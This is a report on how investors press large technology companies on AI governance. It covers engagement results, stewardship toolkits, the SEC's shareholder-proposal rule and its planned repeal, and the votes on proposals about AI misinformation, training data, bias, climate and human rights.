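| Replied to investors | HCL, Logitech, ServiceNow, Tele2 |
| Contacted, but did not reply to investors | Analog Devices, MTN |
| Not on the contact list | Digital Realty, e&, Kyocera |

Six of the 77 companies on the contact list (8%) published principles for the first time, compared with three of the other 120 or so (about 2%). The difference favours the coalition, but it rests on only nine companies. Investors had also deliberately picked many companies without principles, so the contacted group had more companies that could still publish for the first time.

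First-time publications fell from 19 in 2024 to nine in 2025, even though the coalition was at its largest and investors were contacting more companies than in the first phase. The companies willing to publish may already have done so. WBA also worries that weaker regulation in the United States and Europe is taking pressure off large firms. If so, regulation probably caused some of the earlier rise.

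Investors probably brought forward some announcements, mainly at companies already inclined to make them, but there is no good evidence that they caused most of the increase. The question matters little for the biggest developers, because WBA dates Microsoft's principles to 2016, Alphabet's to 2018 and Meta's to 2021. Amazon was not among the 52 companies with principles in September 2023.

### What the toolkits tell investors to ask

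Many stewardship staff are not AI specialists and need help deciding what to ask in meetings with companies. Several organisations have written toolkits for them, including the World Economic Forum and the Responsible Investment Association Australasia. The coalition has its own list of questions and metrics. The Canadian investor group SHARE, which also files shareholder proposals, published a briefing in February 2026.

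A company can answer some of the questions on the coalition's list with a document, including "Does the company have a committee with oversight of ethical AI?" But the coalition also tells investors to look for a committee with a mandate to veto AI products, which would constrain a company in a hurry. On red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, investors should expect evidence that the tests are effective, with outside consultants involved if possible. WBA describes the list as flexible, so a member can skip the hardest items.

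Makinde and Lee, in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, SHARE's briefing, set out ten issues to raise:

- whether the board and management oversee AI risk and know enough to do so
- how the company identifies and reduces risks
- whether it follows national and international standards
- internal and external audits, including of whether AI results are trustworthy
- the use of outside experts on human rights and the environment
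- human-rights due diligence
- ways for people outside the company to report harm or seek a remedy
- checks on AI suppliers
- public reporting, with numbers as well as description
- lobbying on AI regulation

Lobbying is a useful addition, because the coalition's list doesn't mention it and a company's position on a bill may matter more than its principles. But the briefing only names topics and leaves investors to write the questions. This is a weakness, because a topic like "risk management processes" could lead to either a searching conversation or a short presentation that tells investors little.

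For judging the answers, Makinde and Lee suggest the SHARP framework, devised by Öykü Işık and Ankita Goswami of the business school IMD. It has five parts:

- structure ownership, so that each project has someone responsible for ethics
- hardwire ethics into everyday procedures
- align ethical risk with business risk
- reward responsible behaviour
- practise ethical judgement as well as compliance

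The part about rewards is probably the most revealing to discuss in a meeting. An investor could ask whether a manager who delays a launch because of a bad test result loses any bonus, and a company that has never considered this will find it hard to improvise an answer.

Neither toolkit gives much guidance on telling a good answer from one that is only polished. The table suggests evidence that would help. Its questions paraphrase the toolkits, and the last two columns are illustrative.

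| Question | Toolkit | Weak answer | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who on the board oversees AI risk? | Both | The whole board takes AI seriously | A committee charter that names AI risk, and a decision the committee changed |
| Can the ethics committee veto a product? | Coalition | A list of its members | A product it delayed or stopped, and the reason |
| Does the company assess AI's impact on human rights? | Both | Yes, regularly | A published assessment that names the product, the people affected and the changes made |
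| Does red teaming work? | Coalition | The company tests every model | Who the testers were, what they found and what the company fixed before release |
| How does the company lobby on AI rules? | SHARE | It supports sensible regulation | The bills it backed or opposed, directly and through trade associations |

Some companies have already produced evidence of this kind. After talks with SHARE, the Canadian software company Open Text added AI risk to its audit committee's charter. Anyone can check that change, but a charter only shows who is responsible, not whether they ask difficult questions. The German software company SAP told the coalition that it had put about 1,500 AI cases through an ethics review in recent years and that it declines projects that fail. The number it had declined would be more informative, because it would help show whether the review affects which projects go ahead.

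The toolkits are better suited to companies that use AI than to those that train frontier models. Of SHARE's ten issues, only the one on suppliers is aimed mainly at a particular type of company, those that buy AI instead of building it. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) argues that discussions of AI governance often focus on technical safety and frontier models, and that company-level accountability deserves equal attention. At Alphabet or Meta, technical safety and company accountability are hard to separate, because the company decides how to test a frontier model and whether to release it. An investor could start with the coalition's question about red teaming and ask it about the developer's latest model by name.

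Companies' answers to investors also follow no common format, so investors can't easily compare what Microsoft tells one of them with what Amazon tells another. ImpactAlpha's *Shaping the algorithm* reports that the non-profit Partnership on AI is developing a standard for managing and disclosing AI risk, modelled on the one many companies use for climate risk.

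## How a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gave the Collective Impact Coalition's investors little or no reply. A shareholder proposal is harder to avoid, because Rule 14a-8 lets a company leave one off the ballot only for reasons on a fixed list.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the first version of the rule in 1942. By then most shareholders of large companies voted by proxy, sending in a form that authorised someone else to cast their votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), the SEC reasoned that a company misled these shareholders if it asked for their votes without mentioning a proposal it knew someone would raise. The rule was still in force on 6 December 2026, but the SEC planned to abolish it and its staff had stopped giving opinions on disputes about it.

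### Who can file

A filer needs only a small stake, and a smaller one if it has held the shares for longer. The text of the rule, the SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, gives three alternatives:

| Shares held continuously for at least | Minimum value |
|---|---|
| Three years | $2,000 |
| Two years | $15,000 |
| One year | $25,000 |

Until the SEC tightened the rule in 2020, $2,000 of stock held for one year was enough to file a proposal. Shareholders can't pool their holdings to reach an ownership threshold, and each can file only one proposal per meeting.

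These thresholds matter to individuals and small charities, but not to a pension fund with a billion dollars in Microsoft. A filer can also appoint a representative, so a campaign group that owns no shares can act for a supporter who owns a few thousand dollars' worth.

The proposal and its supporting argument together can't exceed 500 words, about a page. That leaves little room to explain an unfamiliar risk and request action on it.

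### From filing to the vote

The company must receive the proposal at least 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement. Alphabet dated its 2026 statement 24 April, so the deadline for its 2027 meeting falls around 25 December 2026. The table shows when the other steps would happen if a filer submitted on the last day and Alphabet published its next proxy statement on 24 April 2027.

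| Step | Time limit in the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company receives the proposal | 120 days before the anniversary of the last proxy statement | 25 December 2026 |
| Filer offers times to meet the company | 10 to 30 days after submission | 4 to 24 January 2027 |
| Company points out a defect, such as missing proof of ownership | 14 days after receipt | 8 January |
| Filer corrects the defect | 14 days after hearing of it | 22 January |
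| Company notifies the SEC and the filer that it will leave the proposal out | 80 days before the proxy statement | 3 February |
| Company sends the filer the board's opposing statement | 30 days before the proxy statement | 25 March |
| Shareholders vote | None | Late May or early June |

A proposal about a company's newest AI model would therefore reach shareholders about five months after the filer wrote it, and the company might have replaced the model by then. This is one reason to ask about a company's procedures instead of a particular product.

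The two sides can negotiate at the January meeting. The company may offer to publish a policy or a report if the filer withdraws the proposal. The Congressional Research Service compares these settlements to contracts and notes that their terms are often private and that nobody keeps a central record of them. Filers withdrew a record 49% of environmental and social proposals in 2021.

Proposals on AI rarely end in a settlement. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average of 90% of them have gone to a vote each year since 2024, which means only about a tenth were settled or excluded. Companies may be offering filers very little on AI, or filers may prefer the publicity of a vote.

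If the filer doesn't withdraw the proposal, the board usually prints its reasons for opposing it in the proxy statement. The rule sets no word limit for the board. The filer can complain to the company and SEC staff about false or misleading claims, but gets no space in the statement to reply. Some filers publish a reply separately as an "exempt solicitation", a public message that urges other shareholders to vote a certain way without collecting their votes.

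The filer or a representative then has to present the proposal at the meeting. If neither turns up and they have no good excuse, the company can leave out all of that filer's proposals for the next two calendar years. Shareholders can vote for or against the proposal or abstain, and most will have voted by proxy before the presentation.

### Grounds for leaving a proposal out

The rule lists 13 substantive grounds for exclusion and puts the burden of proof on the company. Some, such as the one for proposals about the size of dividends, have nothing to do with AI.

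The most important exclusion for AI covers "ordinary business operations". The SEC added it in 1954 to keep shareholders from trying to run companies through annual meetings. Read literally, it would exclude almost any proposal about how a technology company builds or sells its products. But in 1976 the SEC announced that proposals with significant policy implications would generally fall outside the exclusion.

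In the early 1950s, SEC staff let the bus company Greyhound omit a proposal that it consider ending racially segregated seating. Staff later let Dow Chemical omit a request to stop making napalm, and in 1970 a federal appeals court told the SEC to explain why. The court feared that companies could exclude "practically any" proposal as either too specific or too general. The Supreme Court later vacated the ruling because the dispute had become moot, but the appeals court's concern still applies to proposals on AI. A filer has to show that the subject matters to society without giving detailed instructions for handling it.

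A proposal that is too detailed may fail the second part of the ordinary-business test, which concerns micromanagement. If a shareholder asked Alphabet to report on how it limits deepfakes (realistic fake videos) on YouTube, Alphabet could choose how to write the report. If the proposal instead specified which detection software Alphabet must install and in which month, Alphabet would have a good case for excluding it. A request for a report can also fail if it specifies the contents in great detail.

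Companies can also exclude a proposal that they have already "substantially implemented", even if they have not done exactly what the filer asked. A company with published AI principles and an annual report on responsible AI can argue that these meet the proposal's main objective. The documents that investors ask for in private can therefore help a company keep later proposals off the ballot. Filers can reduce this risk by asking for something the existing reports clearly lack, such as evidence of whether a safeguard works.

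A company can also exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as an earlier one if the latest vote took place in the previous three calendar years and support fell below a threshold. The threshold is 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if twice, and 25% if three or more times.

The results in Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) show how this affects AI proposals. The last column assumes that shareholders had not voted on the subject before 2025.

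| Subject and company | 2025 vote | 2026 vote | Can a filer bring it back in 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI and data centres on climate targets, Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% | Yes, but it would then need 25% |
| Use of outside data to train AI, Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% | Alphabet could exclude it until 2030 |
| Use of outside data to train AI, Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% | Meta could exclude it until 2030 |

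Founders' votes count towards these percentages, so the thresholds are harder to reach at Alphabet and Meta. The test applies to the proposal's subject, regardless of who filed it, so a badly written proposal that gets 3% can give the company grounds to exclude a better one on the same subject from another shareholder.

### How the ordinary-business test was applied to Apple

Until late 2025, companies rarely excluded a proposal without consulting SEC staff. A company would send a no-action request, and the staff would usually reply either that they would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out or that they disagreed with its reasons. These replies were not legally binding, but most companies and filers treated them as final.

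The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, filed AI proposals at Apple, Disney and other companies for the 2024 season. The Apple proposal requested a report on the company's use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple and Disney tried to exclude the proposals as ordinary business, arguing that they concerned matters such as a company's choice of technologies.

SEC staff rejected both requests in January 2024. They concluded that the Apple proposal went beyond ordinary business and did not micromanage the company. Intelligize's *New Report Explores the Effects of Shareholder Activists’ AI-Related Proposals* describes several prominent companies that failed to get the staff's backing to exclude AI proposals that season.

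Staff replies contain very little reasoning, so it is hard to be sure why Apple lost. The guidance in force at the time probably helped the unions, because it told staff to consider whether an issue had a broad impact on society, even if it was not especially significant to the company. It may also have helped that Apple could have satisfied the proposal without changing how it used AI.

### The SEC's staff withdraw

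In February 2025, SEC staff replaced that guidance with Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, under which an issue has to be significant to the particular company. This affects AI developers less than most businesses, because a company like Alphabet would struggle to argue that AI is insignificant to its business, whereas a supermarket chain might be able to.

The bulletin's return to a broader view of micromanagement is a bigger problem for filers, because that view applies no matter how important AI is to the company. Grogan-Fenn (2025), in *Shareholder Setback*, reports a surge in no-action requests after the change.

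A government shutdown in October 2025 then stopped SEC staff from replying. In August, Microsoft had asked the staff to support its exclusion of a proposal from the investor John Chevedden for an independent board chair. It got no answer before the shutdown and omitted the proposal anyway, saying Chevedden had missed the deadline. Chevedden disputed this and urged shareholders to vote against the director who chaired Microsoft's governance committee. The exclusion did not affect proposals on AI, which were three of the six left on the ballot.

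That same month the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested a much wider ground for exclusion. The rule lets companies omit proposals that are improper under state law, and Atkins argued this might apply to all non-binding proposals at Delaware companies. By some estimates, about 98% of proposals are non-binding. No company asked the staff to approve an exclusion on this ground during the 2025–2026 season, perhaps because doing so would have angered shareholders.

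On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop reviewing almost all other exclusions for the season, citing a backlog from the shutdown. A company that wanted a letter could still get one by stating that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out. The staff would then reply that they did not object, relying only on that statement.

SEC staff stopped answering exclusion notices of any kind on 14 August 2026, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). Companies still have to file the notices and meet the rule's tests. They also formally bear the burden of proof, but nobody makes them meet it unless the shareholder who filed the proposal sues.

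### The 2026 season

The figures for the market as a whole do not show the large increase in exclusions that critics of the November announcement expected. The figures for all US companies come from Zepralka and colleagues, except for the 2025 count of exclusion requests, which comes from *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* by Ising, Mueller and colleagues. Glass Lewis counted the filings at the three technology companies.

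| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted, all US companies | 951 | about 789 |
| Exclusion requests or notices, all US companies | more than 378 | about 191 |
| Proposals on AI, all US companies | 18 | 20 |
| Exclusion requests or notices, Amazon | 12 | 7 |
| Exclusion requests or notices, Alphabet | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusion requests or notices, Meta | 2 | 0 |

Total submissions fell by 17%. The staff's withdrawal may have discouraged some filers, but it can't explain the whole trend, because environmental proposals had fallen from 182 in 2024 to 138 in 2025, before the announcement. Proposals on AI increased slightly.

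Companies received a "no objection" letter for 158 of the 191 exclusion notices, sought no reply to 15, and withdrew the other 18. Every company that asked for a letter and didn't withdraw its notice received one, so the letters were weak evidence that the exclusions were justified.

Amazon's case is more worrying for filers. In 2025 Amazon objected to 12 proposals. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon objected to seven proposals and none went to a vote. At the same share as in 2025, about two would have. Glass Lewis attributes much of the difference to the lack of SEC review. This seems right, although the proposals were different and filers may have withdrawn some of them. Glass Lewis does not give the subjects of the seven, so it is unclear how many concerned AI.

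Fear of lawsuits seems to have restrained other companies. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counts five suits over excluded proposals in a single month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. In one of the five, New York City's pension fund for public employees sued AT&T in February 2026 over a proposal on workforce diversity data, and the two sides settled.

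A court can order a company to include a proposal, but the filer has to sue and usually needs an emergency order before the company sends out its proxy statement. A large pension fund can afford to sue, but a charity with $2,000 of Amazon shares probably can't. The lack of SEC review therefore hurts small filers much more than large ones.

Court outcomes are also hard to predict. Another Jones Day article, *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores the Need for Shareholder Proposal Reform*, describes three rulings on the ordinary-business exclusion that reached seemingly different conclusions under the same legal framework. Companies face much the same risks in 2027 as in 2026, according to *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, an analysis on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum.

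### The proposal to rescind the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing mainly that it never had the power to adopt the rule. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC regulate how companies ask shareholders for their proxies. Atkins reads the Act as a disclosure law, and what shareholders may vote on has traditionally been a matter of state law. On this view, a federal rule on who can put which proposals on a company's ballot goes beyond disclosure and intrudes on the states' authority.

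The SEC adopted the shareholder proposal rule as a disclosure measure, and a federal appeals court upheld its authority to do so in *SEC v. Transamerica* (1947).

The SEC also gives policy reasons, which could support repeal even if a court rejected its reading of the Act. It argues that the rule's original justifications have weakened, that the rule forces it to make judgements about state law, and that a federal standard has kept states and companies from developing their own standards. Business critics add that all shareholders pay for a process that a few people use. Ising and colleagues, lawyers at Gibson Dunn, report that the ten most active filers accounted for a substantial majority of the proposals in 2025.

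The SEC wants to change Rule 14a-4(c) at the same time. Even without Rule 14a-8, a shareholder could stand up at the annual meeting and make a proposal. But the company would hold the proxies of most shareholders who had voted in advance, and it could often use them to vote the proposal down.

At present a filer can get around this by sending its own proxy materials to holders of enough shares to pass the proposal. The company must then list the proposal on its own voting form if it wants to use the proxies it collects to vote on it. Unions used this method at the mining company Warrior Met Coal in 2024 and got five proposals onto the form. The amendment would give companies more freedom to vote proxies on proposals they had not listed, although shareholders could tick a box to prevent this for their own shares.

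### What states and companies would decide

If the SEC repeals the rule, a filer's rights will depend on where the company is incorporated and on its bylaws. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, the law is unclear on whether shareholders have a right to make non-binding proposals. The state's corporate law allows "proper business" at an annual meeting but does not define the phrase. Defenders of non-binding proposals argue that the right to make them follows from shareholders' other powers, such as electing and removing directors. Atkins has cited an article concluding that shareholders have no inherent right to make them.

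Delaware law lets shareholders change a company's bylaws with a binding vote. In 2008 the state's supreme court held that such a bylaw can govern how a company makes decisions but can't dictate a particular business decision. A bylaw that set up a procedure for reviewing AI risks might be valid under that test, but one that banned a model's release probably would not be. A Delaware ruling would not settle the question for Microsoft, which is incorporated in Washington state.

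Texas has gone furthest in restricting proposals. Since 2025 it has let eligible companies require a filer to have held $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of the voting stock, for six months, and to seek the support of holders of at least 67% of the voting power. A large pension fund could easily meet the $1 million test at a big technology company, but it would still have to pay for a campaign to reach most of the other shareholders.

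Companies could also write their own rules for printing proposals. Ising and colleagues expect these to use objective limits, such as a minimum shareholding or a cap on the number of proposals, because nobody would be available to judge what counts as ordinary business. Without an ordinary-business test, a shareholder who met the company's limits might find it easier to raise a detailed question about AI than under Rule 14a-8.

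Companies have granted shareholders rights of this kind before. In 2014, fewer than 1% of S&P 500 companies let large, long-term shareholders put their own director candidates on the company's voting form, and 85% did by 2024. But investors won much of that change by filing proposals under Rule 14a-8, which would no longer be available to them. Filers who want a bylaw protecting their rights would do well to propose it while the rule still exists, although the founders of Alphabet and Meta could defeat it at those companies.

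### Objections and current status

Investors began objecting before the SEC published its plan. In a petition that ESG Dive covered in July 2026, the signatories called proposals "one of the few mechanisms" by which scattered owners can hold management to account. They asked the SEC to consider keeping the federal rules while ending the no-action process. This would address the complaint that the SEC spends too much time on disputes, but not the argument that the agency lacks legal authority.

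As You Sow (2026), a non-profit that represents shareholders and has led AI proposals at Microsoft, condemned the plan as an end to 83 years of federal enforcement. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also opposes it. Others told Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, that states might weaken shareholders' rights to attract companies, in a "race to bottom".

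Boards could also lose useful information. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) points out that directors learn from votes what shareholders think, which is most useful on newer subjects such as AI, where investors haven't settled what they expect. Private meetings can provide some of this information, but they don't show a board how many shareholders agree.

The public comment period ended on 20 November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Seeks Comments on Extending Boring Proxy Form Rules* (2026). The SEC must consider the comments before adopting a final rule. Lawyers told Webb and Gambetta that a court challenge could pause the repeal. Zepralka and colleagues, writing before the SEC published its plan, thought new rules were unlikely to take effect in time for the 2027 season. Shareholders preparing proposals for spring 2027 can therefore still use Rule 14a-8, but they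 cannot consult SEC staff if a company rejects their proposals.

A week after the SEC's announcement, Holloway (2026) reported in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that Microsoft had agreed to keep these rights despite the SEC's plan. Shareholders should be able to file proposals for the 2027 meeting even if the SEC has repealed the rule, provided the meeting is in December as usual. The commitment is voluntary and short, and it binds no other company. A right to file also doesn't guarantee a place on the ballot, as Chevedden found at Microsoft in 2025.

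## Proposals asking for reports on harms from AI

Shareholders who use Rule 14a-8 to raise AI at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta often ask the board for a report, a request that is harder for a company to exclude as ordinary business than an instruction to act. Many of these proposals ask the board to describe the risks a particular harm poses to the company and the public, explain what the company is doing about them, and show whether those efforts work. Companies have usually published something on the risks and their efforts, but they disclose much less about results.

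The table gives the votes in favour of 18 such proposals. Microsoft's 2025 figures come from the company (Microsoft, 2025), and most of the others come from PRI's database of proposals or Glass Lewis.

| Subject of the report | Company | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation from generative AI | Microsoft | 21% (2023), 18.7% (2024) |
| Outside data used to train AI | Microsoft | 36.2% (2024), 13.4% (2025) |
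| Outside data used to train AI | Alphabet | 12.4% (2025), 12.3% (2026) |
| Outside data used to train AI | Meta | 9.9% (2025), 10.2% (2026) |
| Outside data used to train AI | Amazon | 10.8% (2025) |
| Religious or political bias in generative AI | Alphabet | 0.5% (2025) |
| Censorship in generative AI | Microsoft | 0.7% (2025) |
| Involvement in weapons development | Microsoft | 15.3% (2024) |
| Data centres in countries with poor human rights records | Microsoft | 27.5% (2025) |
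| Human-rights due diligence on customers' misuse | Microsoft | 26.3% (2025), next vote due 8 December 2026 |
| Climate targets and AI's energy use | Amazon | 20.1% (2025), 18.4% (2026) |
| Climate targets and AI's energy use | Alphabet | 7.4% (2026) |
| AI tools for oil and gas production | Microsoft | 8.8% (2025) |

None of the 18 passed. Because the founders' votes count, a 12% result at Alphabet means more outside support than 12% at Microsoft.

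### Misinformation from generative AI

Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm that campaigns on social and environmental issues, put a proposal on AI misinformation to Microsoft's shareholders on 7 December 2023. Krist Novoselic, the bassist of Nirvana and a long-time Microsoft shareholder, presented it. Goldman (2024) reports in *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* that he accused the company of "releasing this nascent technology without the appropriate guardrails".

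Arjuna filed similar proposals at Meta and Alphabet for their 2024 meetings. It asked Meta for an annual report on its role in spreading misinformation through generative AI. The report would cover the risks to Meta's operations, its finances and public welfare, what Meta planned to do about the harm, and how it would measure whether that worked. Meta's board replied that it already oversaw "five pillars of Responsible AI" and that the company had invested in fighting misinformation. Alphabet's board pointed to its risk frameworks, product policies and testing.

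The subject came up again at Microsoft in December 2024. PRI's *Report on AI Misinformation and Disinformation* reproduces the filers' evidence, which included a *Washington Post* finding that Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave inadequate or inaccurate answers to about 10% of questions. Another study found that the chatbot gave wrong answers about elections when responding in languages other than English, where Microsoft had put fewer limits on it. These findings are good evidence that the chatbot made mistakes, but they don't show that the mistakes changed anyone's vote.

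The legal argument is stronger. Section 230, an American law, protects technology companies from liability for what their users post. The filers cited legal experts who doubt that it covers text generated by a company's own model. If they are right, Microsoft could be sued over any defamatory answer its model gives, so even investors who aren't concerned about democracy have a reason to want the report.

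In 2026 Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, asked Alphabet for an outside party's assessment of what more the company could do to reduce false information "on the platform". This was more demanding than asking Alphabet to report on its own work. Open MIC, a non-profit that organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies, supported the proposal. The argument for the proposal is almost entirely about AI, but the request itself does not mention AI, so it would also cover an ordinary YouTube video made by a person.

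Alphabet (2026), the company's proxy statement, includes Vancity's argument for the proposal and the board's response. Vancity cited NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of information sources and found that Gemini, Google's main AI model, "spreads false claims" nearly 17% of the time. The headline of the same audit gives 35% for AI models generally, so Gemini did better than most. Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026) applies the 17% figure to the AI summaries in Google's search results, which billions of people see, while the proposal applies it to Gemini. NewsGuard also found that a Google image generator advanced false claims 100% of the time when prompted to, which shows that the tool lacked a safeguard but not how often people misuse it.

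Vancity's evidence of harm to Alphabet was firmer. Vancity listed lawsuits in Delaware, Washington DC, Minnesota and Brazil over false AI output. Google had also withdrawn a model, Gemma, from one of its services after a US senator said the model had invented serious criminal allegations about her.

The board replied with more detail than in 2024. It said that an internal team had run over 350 exercises in 2025 to provoke harmful output, that a tool called SynthID puts invisible watermarks in AI-generated content, and that Alphabet works with independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. But the board did not say what the team had found. Vancity had asked for an outsider's view of what was missing, which a list of Alphabet's existing measures can't provide.

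### Where the training data comes from

The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative watchdog group, wants AI developers to report on their training data. Its 2024 proposal at Microsoft received the highest vote in the table. According to PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, NLPC asked Microsoft for an annual report on the risks to the company and to public welfare from "unethical or improper usage of external data" in AI development, the steps Microsoft takes to address those risks, and how it measures their effect.

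Much of the evidence concerned OpenAI, whose models Microsoft uses. NLPC cited a *New York Times* copyright suit against both companies and allegations that OpenAI had collected private conversations and medical data from the web without permission. NLPC also mentioned Recall, a planned Windows feature that takes screenshots of the user's activity. Recall caused a privacy controversy, but it has little to do with how companies obtained training data.

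Amazon and Alphabet received almost the same request, supported by a different list of misconduct for each company. In PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC*, the filer concedes that Amazon had not rushed to bring consumer AI products to market. The case therefore rests on Amazon's handling of customer data, including a claim that it shares data from its Alexa voice assistant with as many as 41 advertising partners. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* cites an Irish regulator's inquiry into one of the company's AI models, which bears directly on the request. But most of its other examples, such as tracking people who browsed in Chrome's "incognito" mode, are about advertising.

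Alphabet's board answered in 2026 that the company keeps an "auditable" record of where each model's data came from and how the company uses that data. The board also noted that publishers have been able to keep their sites out of Google's AI training since 2023. Investors would probably want to know about the internal record, and a report could include the share of training data that has a documented licence or the number of publishers that have opted out. The board gave no such figures, and it did not explain how Alphabet measures the effect of its safeguards, which the proposal had specifically requested.

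Support at Microsoft fell by 23 percentage points in a year. A drop that large usually means that a proxy adviser or a few of the biggest asset managers changed position, so the 36% may not reflect settled investor demand for information about training data.

### Political and religious bias

Other conservative filers worry that AI companies suppress opinions. In 2025, one asked Alphabet to report on how it oversees the risk of generative AI "bias against religion (including religious views) or political views", and whether this affects people's civil rights. PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI* gives the full argument that companies use vague policies on "misinformation" and "hate speech" to block discussion of subjects such as COVID-19 and abortion. It cites a business index on viewpoint diversity published by the Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian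 legal group.

The filer's best evidence was that Gemini had produced pictures showing American founding fathers and Nazis as black. This showed that a company's attempt to correct one bias can produce absurd results, and that its testing had missed the problem. It is weak evidence of how Gemini treats religious believers, and the filer offered no test results on that question.

In 2026 a different conservative group, the National Center for Public Policy Research, filed a proposal about the political views of Alphabet's leaders. The board answered that Alphabet provides "platforms for a wide range of information, viewpoints, and ideas" as a matter of principle and business interest, and referred shareholders to its reports on responsible AI. Someone who suspects the company of bias has no way to check the board's assurance.

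The proposals on bias and censorship got less than 1% of the vote at both Alphabet and Microsoft. That is far below the lowest threshold for resubmitting a subject, so both companies can keep the subject off the ballot until 2029. A request for Microsoft to audit censorship risks in its European Security Program got 0.8%.

### Advertising and child safety

SHARE, the Canadian investor group, asked Alphabet in 2025 to assess how its AI-driven targeted advertising affects human rights, and made its case to other shareholders in *Stockholder Proposal Number 12 Regarding Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2025). An impact assessment takes more work than a report on policy, and the World Benchmarking Alliance found that it was the disclosure companies were least likely to provide.

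Alphabet's policies ban advertisers from using race, religion or sexual orientation to personalise advertisements, as the board pointed out in 2026 in response to another proposal. The ban covers deliberate targeting, but an algorithm that learns from people's behaviour could still show a job advertisement mostly to men. An assessment could test whether this happens.

Alphabet shareholders rejected SHARE's proposal on 6 June 2025, along with every other investor proposal that day, including one on child safety (TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board*). Child safety proposals involve AI where an algorithm chooses what a child watches or a chatbot talks to the child, but much of the subject is age limits, moderation and contact with strangers.

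### Energy, water and climate goals

Trillium, an American sustainable investment firm, led a 2026 proposal asking Alphabet how it would meet its climate commitments "given the massively growing energy demand" from AI and data centres. Alphabet aims to halve its emissions by 2030 compared with 2019. By 2024 they had risen by 51%, according to PRI's *Enhanced Disclosure of Climate Transition Plans*. If both figures measure the same emissions, Alphabet would have to cut them by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2030 to meet its target.

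This request is among the best supported by evidence, because it compares a company's own target with its own figures. Trillium suggested that the report include a stress test of the strategy, contingency plans and an estimate of how much carbon Alphabet would need to remove from the air to make up the difference. The proposal still received only 7.4% of the vote. A proposal on the same subject at Amazon received more than twice that share in the same year.

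Another 2026 proposal at Alphabet concerned the water used to cool data centres. The filer asked the company to show how its water use serves shareholder value and the growth of AI, and to leave out "non-fiduciary metrics". In PRI's *Report on water usage and AI development at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the filer cites other companies' move away from "activist-driven timelines" as a reason for Alphabet to take a "pragmatic, fiduciary approach" to water.

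Alphabet's board had a reasonably good answer on water. The company already publishes water use for each data centre location, and in 2024 it took 72% of its fresh water from sources at low risk of depletion. The board added that water cooling can reduce energy use by about 10% compared with air cooling, so saving water may raise emissions. However, the filer mainly wanted an estimate of the money at risk if a drought closes a data centre, which the published data does not include.

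A 2025 proposal at Microsoft addressed customers' contribution to climate change. It asked for a report on the AI tools the company sells to oil and gas producers.

### Use by governments and armed forces

The proposals on government use have recently done better than most. In 2024 shareholders asked Microsoft for an independent report on the risks of "being identified as a company involved in the development of weapons". PRI's *Report on Risks of Weapons Development* shows that the request covered only risks to Microsoft's reputation and finances. Under that wording, a weapon could kill anyone without counting as a risk, as long as it worked as intended and attracted no publicity.

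Two proposals to Microsoft in 2025 dealt more directly with harm to people, and each got over a quarter of the vote. An individual shareholder asked the company to report on its data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records, where the state might use Microsoft's technology for surveillance or repression. A group of mainly faith-based investors asked for a report on how effective Microsoft's human-rights due diligence is at "preventing, identifying, and addressing customer misuse" of its AI and cloud services in any country, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*.

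The group's main example was the Israeli military's reported use of Microsoft's technology in Gaza. It also cited Chinese start-ups that worked with the police in Xinjiang after Microsoft had supported them. Microsoft had said in May 2025 that an internal review and an outside firm found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. But it admitted that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers.

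The proxy adviser ISS recommended voting for the proposal, which GeekWire called a rare endorsement for a first-time filing, while Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. A month before the vote, Microsoft sent shareholders material describing stronger due diligence and a new portal for reporting concerns about its technology (Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025)). JLens, an investment adviser linked to the Anti-Defamation League, campaigned against the proposal. ADL (2025) welcomed the defeat of the proposal, which it described as a call for "conflict-specific human rights due diligence targeting Israel".

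That description fits the supporting argument much better than the request. The request names no country, and Microsoft could have answered it with a study of its customers worldwide. But shareholders vote on the request and the argument together, and most of the text was about Gaza. Some who wanted better due diligence may have been unwilling to endorse the filers' language about genocide.

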